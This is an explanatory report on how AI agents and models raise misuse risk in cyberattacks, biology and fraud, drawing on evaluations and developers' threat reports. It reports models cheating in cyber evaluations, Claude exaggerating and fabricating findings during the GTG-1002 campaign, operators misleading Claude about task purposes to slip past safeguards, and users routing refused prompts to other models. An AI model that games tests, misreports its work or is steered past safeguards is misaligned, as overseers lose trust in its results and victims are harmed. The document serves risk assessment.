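Tools help less when the model has misunderstood what the task requires. A program will join the wrong pieces of DNA without reporting an error. AISI's agents, which used models released up to October 2025, could find the sequences but struggled to design a whole plasmid, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

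The loop's greatest advantage is probably that it lets a model recover from its mistakes. Suppose that a task has 32 steps, that each attempt at a step succeeds 90% of the time, and that the agent always notices when an attempt has failed:

| Retries allowed at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| One | 72% |
| Two | 97% |

The model is no more accurate in the last row than in the first. The calculation assumes that the agent notices its failures. If it can't tell that a step went wrong, it won't retry, and its chance of success stays at 3%. Agents should therefore improve fastest on tasks where failures are obvious and retrying is easy.

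### A 32-step attack

Cyberattack is one such task, and it provides the clearest measurements of what agents can do. AISI tests agents on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that an agent can attack without harming anyone. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explains that the agent starts with no login credentials and must find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

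No model had completed it before April 2026. The results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and, for the last two rows, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

| Model | Full attacks completed | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
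| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |

With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 completions is not reliable. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much by chance more than a third of the time. The later version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved that range before.

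These results depend on how much computing AISI pays for. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing budget added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. A group with more money could get further with the same model.

The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects. It had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the agent began with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but said it could not tell from the test whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

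### How fast the tasks are getting longer

To measure the trend, AISI uses a separate set of shorter hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a given probability, here 80%. In AISI's setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. If horizons double every *d* months, then after *t* months

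horizon = starting horizon × 2^(*t*/*d*)

In November 2025, AISI estimated *d* at 8 months, which means that horizons grow 2.8-fold in a year. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. That estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Other researchers have found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests that the research firm Lyptus ran with help from ten security professionals. Lyptus estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019.

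Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above AISI's trend. If the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months after Sonnet 4.5, it would have been about 40 minutes when Mythos Preview appeared six months later. But Mythos Preview solved all six tasks rated at eight hours or more on every attempt.

That does not establish an eight-hour horizon or a new doubling time. Six tasks are very few, AISI had timed few human experts on them, and some tasks that take people a long time are easy for agents. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) so that it could compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. In another set of tests, AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a success does not always demonstrate the skill that a task was meant to test.

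### A network with no planted weakness

By the end of 2026, AISI had built a much harder range, called Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with endpoint protection (software that watches each machine for attacks), encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated machine for administrators. The earlier ranges contained weaknesses for the agent to find, but AISI did not plant a route to the goal in this one. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the network took five months to build and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

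Two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardened cyber range in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
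| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A model that succeeds in all 12 runs could still have a true success rate as low as 78%, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance. The models formed hypotheses about the systems they encountered, designed experiments to test those hypotheses and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

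AISI describes important limits to this result. It had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human team watched the network or responded to the attack. One of Windows' main protections for stored credentials was off because it did not work well inside the simulation. Most seriously, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside. The test therefore shows what these models can do once they are partly inside a network.

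Zero Energy may have been harder than reality in other ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up and said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. But he warned against treating the test as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

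A second evaluator, Irregular, found a large but less dramatic improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware in which the model had to find previously unknown flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of those rated hard, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. The jump from never to always on Zero Energy probably exaggerates the difference between the models, since a moderate improvement at each step of a long attack can change the result from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding.

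These tests don't measure uplift, because they show what an agent does alone and have no control group of people. The difference between uplift and what the model can do alone matters less for agents than for chatbots. In the Zero Energy test, AISI gave the models only an objective. If a novice can state the objective and pay the bill, they can use most of the agent's ability.

The attacker would still have to get past the model's safeguards, gain initial access to the network and avoid detection. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimated AI's effect on the overall risk, and found that the AI systems of 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of its nine attack scenarios. The increase came from every factor in the model: more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success and more damage per attack. Gaining initial access was among the steps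 where AI was estimated to help most. These estimates are judgements, mostly from language models playing the part of experts, and the paper advises against using its exact numbers to make decisions.

### Why hacking moves faster than biology

An agent can carry out nearly all of a cyberattack through a computer. It observes the target and issues commands through text, and it usually finds out within seconds whether a command worked. A failed attempt costs a few cents if nobody detects it. Developers can also train models on thousands of hacking and programming tasks, because software can check whether each attempt succeeded.

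Laboratory work lacks most of these advantages. The procedure in the Los Alamos pilot took three days. At that rate, someone could make only 13 attempts, one after another, during the 39 sessions of the Active Site trial. When cells die or a reaction fails, the result often doesn't show the cause, which might be the plan, the materials or a careless movement on the first day. Each failure also uses up supplies.

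The doubling times for cyberattack are therefore a poor guide to biological work as a whole. They may be a better guide to the parts of biology that people do on a computer, such as finding sequences, analysing data and running design software. Even in that work, a program can finish without an error message and still design a molecule that does not work, so an agent gets less reliable feedback than when it tries a password.

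### Agents that operate biological design tools

Biological design tools, which Sandbrink saw as the source of the greatest harm, mainly help experts because they are hard to operate. A user has to know which tool suits the problem, format the input correctly, write scripts, interpret technical output and pass results from one tool to the next.

An agent could do much of the work of using biological tools for someone who lacks the expertise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI companies, describes how in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026). A person would explain the aim in ordinary language, and the agent would choose a tool, run it, explain the output and try again if something failed. This would reduce the expertise needed to use existing tools, even if the agent did nothing to advance biology. The Forum also warns that agents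 might use published papers and open-source software to rebuild tools whose makers restrict access. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black similarly argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that agents that write software could help people modify biological AI tools or build harmful ones.

Evidence for the first part of this account is beginning to appear. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents can perform "initial interactions" with such tools, and concluded that this could lower the expertise a user needs. They also called for tests of whether agents can design something useful with the tools. That question is more important, because getting a design program to run doesn't show that its output works or that a novice chose a sensible problem for it.

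General-purpose models do not seem to be good at biological design on their own. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model with extra training for biological research, which OpenAI offers only to approved organisations. In one test, the model had to design DNA sequences that certain proteins would bind to strongly. OpenAI had set the threshold for significant ability at beating a simple, freely available design program 80% of the time, and the model fell well short. But an agent does not have to match a program that it can download and run. The more relevant test would compare novices who have only the program with novices who have both the program and an agent.

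OpenAI expects a marked change only once the success rate at each step is fairly high, because one weak step can hold back a whole biological project. An agent might therefore improve at individual tasks for years before it makes much difference to a complete project.

### The AI-designed bacteriophages

The most striking demonstration of a biological design tool so far involved bacteriophages (phages), which are viruses that infect bacteria. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research non-profit, used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete phage genomes. These models work much like language models but predict genetic sequences instead of words (Ozkan, 2026). The team made nearly 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. The study appeared in *Science* in August 2026.

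Earlier models had designed single genes and proteins. In Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*, Brian Hie, one of the scientists, explains that a whole genome is harder because many genes have to work together. Some of the new phages killed *E. coli* bacteria more effectively than natural ones. According to CAS, a scientific information service, a mixture of them also cleared strains that had become resistant to the natural phage the designs were based on, which a similar mixture of natural phages could not do.

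Sources disagree about how new the genomes are. The study's preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, claims "substantial evolutionary novelty". The online post *guess i was wrong about aixbio risks* first treated the result as a reason for much greater alarm, but its writer struck out most of the argument after realising that all the generated genomes were more than 90% similar to existing phages. The team had used a well-studied phage, ΦX174, as a template. Plenty of Room's *Is the age of generative biology here?* points out that designs closer to the template were more likely to work.

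Both descriptions can be accurate. The ΦX174 genome has about 5,400 letters, so a genome that matches it at 90% of positions still differs at about 540. Under a common rule, phages that are less than 95% identical belong to different species, so some of the designs would count as new. The objection is a good argument against the idea that Evo invented viruses unlike anything in nature, but it doesn't change the laboratory results, which show that fairly small differences in sequence can produce useful differences in behaviour.

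For judging misuse risk, the study is better evidence of what design tools may do in expert hands than of what novices could do with them. About 1 in 18 of the tested genomes worked, so the team had to build and test hundreds. The phages infect bacteria, and success with a small, thoroughly studied phage is weak evidence about viruses that infect people. Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* describes the special software and laboratory methods the team had to develop around the models. An agent might eventually take over some of the software work. The rest would become harder for more ambitious designs because, according to CAS, the number of candidates that scientists must build and screen rises much faster with genome length than the cost of computing does.

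### Could robots replace the hands?

If the main obstacle is a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, automated equipment might make up for it. Laboratories already use robots to move and mix small amounts of liquid, and some companies run "cloud laboratories", where customers send instructions over the internet and automated equipment carries out the experiment. An AI agent could write those instructions, read the results and plan the next experiment. The Frontier Model Forum expects the combination of agents and automated laboratories to reduce the need for expertise further, but presents this as a prospect for the near future.

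In three laboratory experiments, a liquid-handling robot followed scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a model from 2025, and assembled DNA with the expected sequences. This is direct evidence that a model can turn a biological task into instructions for a machine. However, the procedure was short and standard, and a person must set up this kind of robot, load it with the right materials and deal with anything it was not built to do.

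In the Active Site trial, about four in five novices learned to measure and move liquids by hand, which is the work such robots do best. Far fewer managed the longer tasks, in which they had to keep cells healthy over weeks or work out why an experiment had failed. This suggests that a robot would prevent some careless errors in the longer tasks but would not supply the judgement the novices lacked. A well-equipped cloud laboratory could do more of the work, but its staff might notice what a customer was making. A lone attacker with a private robot would avoid that scrutiny but would not have the staff's help.

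Nobody appears to have published a trial in which novices used an agent and an automated laboratory to complete a whole biological project, so estimates of how much the combination would help are guesses.

### What low uplift from text can predict

A chatbot's results set a rough minimum for what an agent built on the same model can do, because the agent can also just answer questions, but they do not set a maximum. AISI began testing hacking ability in 2023 by asking models questions in a chat, and a low score on such a test would have given little warning of an agent that solves Zero Energy for $168.

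How well a disappointing text-only result predicts what people could do with tools depends on why they failed. Among people in the cloning task who had models and requested materials, only 20% succeeded. Based on the reanalysis, an agent that gave everyone a workable approach would raise that to 41% at most. A perfect robot that followed people's existing plans would raise it to 48%, the share who already had a workable approach. With both, everyone would succeed. No real system would come close to that, but the example shows that two tools that each roughly double the success rate could together increase it fivefold, an effect that a text-only trial cannot reveal.

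Where text-only models provide little uplift because a task needs hands-on skill, equipment or materials, an agent confined to a computer should not help much more, as long as a person still has to do the physical work. This forecast does not apply to cyberattacks, which involve hardly any physical work, and it is already weak for the parts of biology done on a computer.

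## What do images, voice and video add?

Someone using a model through text has to describe what went wrong before the model can explain it. A novice whose cells are dying may leave out the detail that would identify the cause because they don't know it matters. Hand movements are also hard to teach through text. A model that can watch and speak might therefore pass on some of the tacit knowledge that writing cannot convey. If so, trials of text-only models would understate what people could do if they could also show the model their work on camera.

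Images should help novices more than experts, as long as models can interpret them, because experts already notice more of what matters. Suppose a novice mentions the decisive sign 30% of the time, and the model detects it in a photograph 60% of the time. If the two are independent, adding a photograph to the description raises the chance that the model has this information from 30% to 72%. For an expert who would mention the sign 90% of the time, the chance rises only to 96%.

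### Photographs in the Active Site trial

The most direct evidence comes from the Active Site trial, in which models did not significantly improve novices' laboratory results. Hong and colleagues report that about 60% of the model group uploaded images. The true share may be higher, because this figure covers only the OpenAI and Google models. The records for Anthropic's Claude, which produced about a quarter of the group's AI text, did not include uploaded files.

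People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52). This is some evidence against the idea that images help, since cell culture involves judging the health of cells by eye, and photographs should help with that.

But, as with use of the models in general, people who were struggling may have uploaded more. An invented example shows how this could hide a real benefit. Suppose that 100 able participants succeed 80% of the time without photographs, that 100 weaker ones succeed 50% of the time, and that sending photographs adds 10 percentage points for anyone. If 40 of the able participants and 80 of the weaker ones send them, the results are:

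| | People | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent photographs | 120 | 84 | 70% |
| Sent none | 80 | 58 | 72.5% |

Photographs help everyone in this example, yet the people who send them do slightly worse. The opposite bias is also possible, because more diligent participants might upload more images and take better care of their cells. Counting uploads also gives a photograph of unhealthy cells the same weight as a screenshot of a web page. The models dated from mid-2025, so even a well-measured null result would not show what newer ones can do. Righetti writes in his essay for METR that more data will be needed to find out whether images help.

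Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may be better than text for teaching sterile technique and how to assess cells by eye. The ratings support the idea that novices benefit from seeing a procedure, although they are weaker evidence than lab results.

It also makes a large gain from AI-generated video less likely. The internet-only group already had YouTube, so video demonstrations were part of the baseline. A model that produces instructional videos would have to improve on the free ones, perhaps by adapting them to the user's equipment or covering procedures that have no good video.

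### How well models read biological images

A photograph is useful only if the model interprets it correctly. The Virology Capabilities Test should work well for comparing performance with and without images, since 172 of the 279 questions in its latest version need them. But Reflection AI ran only the other 107 and cautions that its results do not represent the full test. Anthropic reports a single overall score for Claude Opus 4.5, on an earlier version that includes images. The gap between the two results could come from the models, the questions or the images.

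Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 has a more useful comparison, from a set of biology tests called LAB-Bench:

| Task | Score | Above the human baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding laboratory protocols | 90.7% | Yes |
| Working with DNA sequences | 85.2% | Yes |
| Planning molecular cloning | 75.8% | Yes |
| Interpreting figures | 69.2% | No |

Only one of the four tasks, interpreting figures, depended on images. It was also the only one on which the model did not beat people, even though it could crop images to look more closely. This suggests that the model's visual ability lagged behind its knowledge in late 2025, although the tasks differ in other ways too. A figure in a scientific paper is also usually much clearer than a phone photograph of a failed experiment.

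*OmniVCBench* (2026) measures how much images help by giving models the same 300 cell biology questions with and without them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.3% with images and 34.7% without. Guessing would have scored 16.7%, since each question had six options. The images therefore helped considerably, but the model could also work out or remember many answers without them. The questions were designed around images, so the gain of about 23 points is probably larger than a photograph would add to an ordinary request for help.

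Some of the remaining errors are basic. One question in *VIALS* (2026), a test of how well models interpret images from the life sciences, asks which panels of tissue slides show clearly defined blood vessels. The correct answer was two panels. All the models identified the one where a stain made the vessels stand out, but almost none identified the other. A novice who relied on such an answer would have no reason to recheck the slides.

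### Live guidance at the bench

A photograph records one moment, and the user has to know when to take it. A system that watches continuously could catch a mistake while there is still time to correct it. The most encouraging result comes from microfabrication, the manufacture of tiny devices in a cleanroom. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called APEX. The user wears goggles that send video to several AI agents and display instructions over the user's view. One agent describes the scene, another works out which step the user has reached, and a third looks for mistakes. In one test, the user was supposed to run a machine at 50 watts for 30 seconds but set it to 100 watts for 10 seconds, and APEX warned them immediately.

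The researchers compared experienced users, novices with APEX and novices with only the operating manuals. In a task that used plasma to etch a surface, novices with manuals often failed to complete the sequence, while those with APEX were as productive as a typical experienced user. In a task that involved spreading a thin film by spinning it, novices with APEX got the thickness within the target range on their first attempt, while those with manuals could not complete the procedure.

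These are large effects on physical work, but they don't show how much the camera contributed. The control group had manuals rather than a chatbot, so the difference combines the benefit of AI advice with the benefit of the camera. Separating the two would require a third group that used the same model in text form. Five of the 13 researchers work for a company called UltraReality Technology, so they may also have a commercial interest.

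APEX also had help that a lone attacker would probably lack. The developers recorded willing experts carrying out the procedures and matched the recordings to each written step, and the system used these demonstrations to guide novices. A wrong machine setting is also visible immediately, whereas contamination in a dish of cells may not show for days.

A general-purpose model with a camera would not match this performance by itself. Depending on the type of error, APEX was 26% to 60% more accurate at detection than general-purpose models that saw only a single frame of the video. Yet APEX runs on Google's general-purpose Gemini models. Much of its advantage came from the surrounding software, which gives the models the written procedure and a record of what the user has already done. Other developers could build similar software, so the poor results from single frames may not last.

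*LabOS* (Cong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for scientific laboratories that also combines AI with smart glasses. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes early pilot tests in the developers' laboratories at Stanford and Princeton. The system compares video from the glasses with a written protocol, talks the wearer through each step and points out lapses in technique, such as failing to keep a surface sterile. This is close to the help that novices in the Active Site trial lacked. But pilots by a system's developers are much weaker evidence than a controlled trial, and Stanford's licensing page lists LabOS as a "Lab Prototype".

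Voice lets people ask for help while their hands are busy. In *Beyond the Desk* (2026), scientists described forgetting details of a procedure or losing track of one task while doing another. Some imagined a voice assistant that would answer questions anywhere in the laboratory or warn them that an incubator door was open. Such an assistant could prevent careless mistakes, but the study only collected ideas and did not test whether they would work.

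Live video can also cause problems, even when the guide is a human expert. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) summarises an emergency-care simulation in which 11 doctors advised 35 ambulance staff through smart glasses. Calls through the glasses had fewer communication breakdowns than radio but took longer than phone calls. The doctors sometimes missed things because of the camera's view, and the local team overheard less of the conversation. An AI guide would have the same limits on what it could see through the camera.

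Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of live AI guidance for novices in a biology laboratory. The results from microfabrication make a substantial effect plausible, especially for procedures that experts have already demonstrated on video. They are weaker evidence about work where the user must find a suitable method and diagnose an unfamiliar failure.

### Cloned voices and faces

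In fraud, sound and video make a false identity more convincing. Anyone can type a message in a chief executive's name, but people tend to treat a familiar voice or face as proof of who is speaking. Attackers can now imitate a voice from recordings (voice cloning) and produce realistic fake videos of real people (deepfakes).

In January 2024, someone posing as the chief financial officer of Arup, a British engineering company, messaged an employee in its Hong Kong office to request a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but put those doubts aside after a video call in which the supposed finance chief and several colleagues looked and sounded like the real people. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about $25 million. Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had downloaded footage in advance and added fake voices.

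This is unusually clear evidence of what video can add, because the same person doubted the written message and believed the call. But it is a single case, and failed attempts rarely make the news, so we can't tell from it how often the method works.

Experiments provide better evidence about how convincing the imitations are. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to belong to the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. People in an experiment know that some of the voices may be fake, whereas a victim usually gets no such warning. But a victim may know the speaker's voice and habits much better than a participant.

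These figures measure deception, not money lost, and criminals can steal a lot without cloning anyone's voice. The FBI put reported losses from business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as an executive or a supplier, at about $2.8 billion in 2024. To measure how much a cloned voice helps criminals, researchers would have to send some targets a written request and others the same request in a cloned voice, then compare how many complied.

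The case that sound and video increase the danger is stronger for impersonation than for laboratory work. Cloned voices demonstrably fool listeners, and at least one large theft depended on fake video after text had raised suspicion. For laboratory work, live visual guidance has shown promising results only in another field. Photographs and voice assistants could plausibly help novices, but have no measured benefit for them. A forecast based on text-only trials is therefore more likely to understate the risk of impersonation than the risk from biology, although one good trial of live guidance could change that.

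## How do adversaries change their methods?

The result of an uplift trial depends partly on how well its participants used the model. Threat actors can get more from the same model by learning to use it better. They can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards, have a model carry out more of the operation, or pick targets and methods that suit what models do well. Developers have caught people doing all of these, mostly in hacking and fraud. There is much less evidence about would-be terrorists, who may adapt more slowly.

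### Practised attackers and protected volunteers

Trials may understate what a practised adversary could do. In written tests, novices using a model often scored lower than the model did alone, and Zhang and colleagues give reasons to think these novices still had a lot to learn. Most participants in the written tasks were paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. Only 12% of participants said the models helped them most by detecting errors. Yet access to models raised the share of answers in which someone corrected a major error by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6 to 67). It had no clear effect on how much independent research people did. Someone who asked a model to check every draft might therefore gain more than these participants did.

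Some users already have AI models review their work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A person in China writing a proposal for a naval weapon had Claude play a hostile expert reviewer after each draft and used the criticism to improve the next one. A group in northern Yemen developing guided rockets ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

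Trials may also overstate what a real attacker could do, because participants have legal access to models and materials, plenty of time and no fear of arrest. An attacker has to hide their purpose, sometimes even in their prompts to the model. The model will probably give worse advice about a component if the prompt doesn't say what it is for. The group in Yemen spread its work over many sessions so that no single one revealed the whole project, and Claude's safeguards still blocked many of the group's requests.

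A trial can overstate an attacker's chance of success and still understate how much the model adds to it. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds 20% of the time, a model raises this to 40%, and people can try up to ten times. Suppose also that the police have a 10% chance of catching the attacker during each attempt, before it can succeed.

| | Succeeds without a model | Succeeds with a model | Gain (percentage points) |
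|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 89% | 99% | 10 |
| Attacker | 62% | 78% | 16 |

Better odds on each attempt help the attacker more than the volunteer, because the volunteer can make up for a low success rate by trying again and the attacker may not be able to. If both could try only once, the volunteer would gain slightly more (20 points against 18).

### From drafting emails to running attacks

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began publishing threat reports in February 2024. The first of those reports described government-linked hackers who used its models to translate, look up public information and fix errors in code. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) similarly found that its Gemini models helped attackers work faster but had not yet given them new abilities.

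As late as October 2025, OpenAI found that attackers were mainly fitting AI into their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) gives the example of Russian-language groups that tried to refine parts of their malware with ChatGPT.

But some attackers had already begun handing more of the work to AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It also described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay.

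### The GTG-1002 campaign

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a hacking group that it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected the group in mid-September 2025. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

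The group built a scaffold that connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools, most of them open-source. A person entered a target, and the software divided the attack into small technical jobs for separate copies of Claude. The copies mapped the network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators misled Claude about the purpose of the work, and each job looked legitimate on its own.

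People approved the main decisions, such as when to start a break-in and what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work overall.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

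Some specialists doubted this account. Dan Tentler, a security researcher, told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more cooperation from models than everyone else could. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other companies could have searched for in their own records. It says it informed the authorities and affected organisations, but outsiders could not check its account.

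The 80% to 90% figure is easy to misread, even if every detail is right. Anthropic based it partly on the pace of the requests, which reached several per second. That pace shows that software was running the model without a person typing each prompt, but it does not show that the model made good decisions. The figure also covers only tactical work, not the skilled labour that presumably went into building the scaffold. Nobody knows how many of the 30 targets the group would have broken into without Claude, though a well-funded state group might have managed a handful.

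Anthropic has an interest in making its model look powerful, and it recommends Claude for cyber defence in the same document. But it also admits that its safeguards failed for a time and that its model fabricated results. Later tests make the central claim more believable. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6, released a few months after the campaign, completed half the steps of a 32-step simulated attack on its own. The campaign is therefore fairly good evidence that a skilled group can hand most of an intrusion's routine work to an agent, but weak evidence of uplift.

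### The methods spread

Most attackers had not gone that far by early 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% of the users had sought help developing tools, mainly malware. Only 54 users (6.5%) had used a model to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network (lateral movement).

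The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Their score combines the user's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact, so it measures how worrying a case looks rather than whether an attack worked. They accept that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also chose accounts they had detailed information about, and these may not be typical.

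Surprisingly, users' technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation (0.28²). The correlation should be stronger if expertise were essential for getting serious help from a model. However, the sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught, and the most skilled may be better at avoiding detection.

In most of the hacking cases in its September 2026 report, Anthropic found that models were carrying out or coordinating the attack. This does not conflict with the 6.5%, because the company picked its most notable and novel cases. They still show that methods like those of GTG-1002 had reached other kinds of attacker:

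- A Russian espionage group used agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rewrite the malware until they no longer did.
- Criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours they also copied login tokens for more than 40 companies, with agents doing nearly all the work.
- A lone French-speaking activist attacked European political organisations and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign platform.

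The September report lists technical traces for several of the cases, and Microsoft had separately described the method that the Russian group used to steal data through hotel Wi-Fi. Outsiders still cannot check how much of each attack Claude performed. A social media user's complaint that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified", quoted in The National (2026), is therefore only partly fair to the report.

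### Choosing what models do well

An attacker can also change the target to suit the tool. Suppose that an agent can break into one company in 20. A spy who needs the secrets of one particular company has a 5% chance of success, but a criminal who will take any victim and tries 30 companies has a 79% chance of breaking into at least one (1 − 0.95³⁰). Cheap, unreliable agents are therefore more useful to criminals who don't care whom they rob than to spies with a specific target. One of the groups in Anthropic's report found a way into an AI company, then tried variations of it on about 30 others within roughly four days. Another downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside.

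Fraudsters have divided the work between models and people in a similar way. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which three-quarters of the profiles were Claude posing as a person. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these fake profiles exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. The company got around one of the main limits of text by paying real people to do what Claude could not, such as appear on live video calls to reassure suspicious users.

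Not every group reorganises its work around models, and an ambitious operation can use AI without owing much of its effect to it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes a Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI gave its highest rating so far for any operation it had disrupted. Yet the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with it. A separate Russian campaign built an elaborate false think tank but seems to have reached few people, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

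### Going where the answers are

When one model refuses, a user can try another. Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan an influence operation against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to help polish status reports on the same campaign. The wider Chinese effort also used DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families that people can run on their own computers.

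Trained scientists behaved the same way in Anthropic's biological cases. In May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developers had set it up to use a competitor's model for prompts that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

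However, switching can leave a user with a less capable model. Another researcher, who was planning work on bird flu, could use only Anthropic's weakest models because the filters on the stronger ones blocked such requests. Anthropic judged that the weakest models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are good evidence that trained people will work around restrictions to get a better model, but they provide little evidence about terrorists or novices.

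The threat reports also show how little any one company can see. Anthropic says it could see only GTG-1002's use of Claude, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. If someone plans an attack with one company's model and writes the code with another's, each company may see only a part that looks harmless. A rise in reported cases could also come from better detection or more users. The reports are therefore much better evidence that a method exists than of how common it is.

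### Models that nobody can take back

No developer monitors someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. AISI put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

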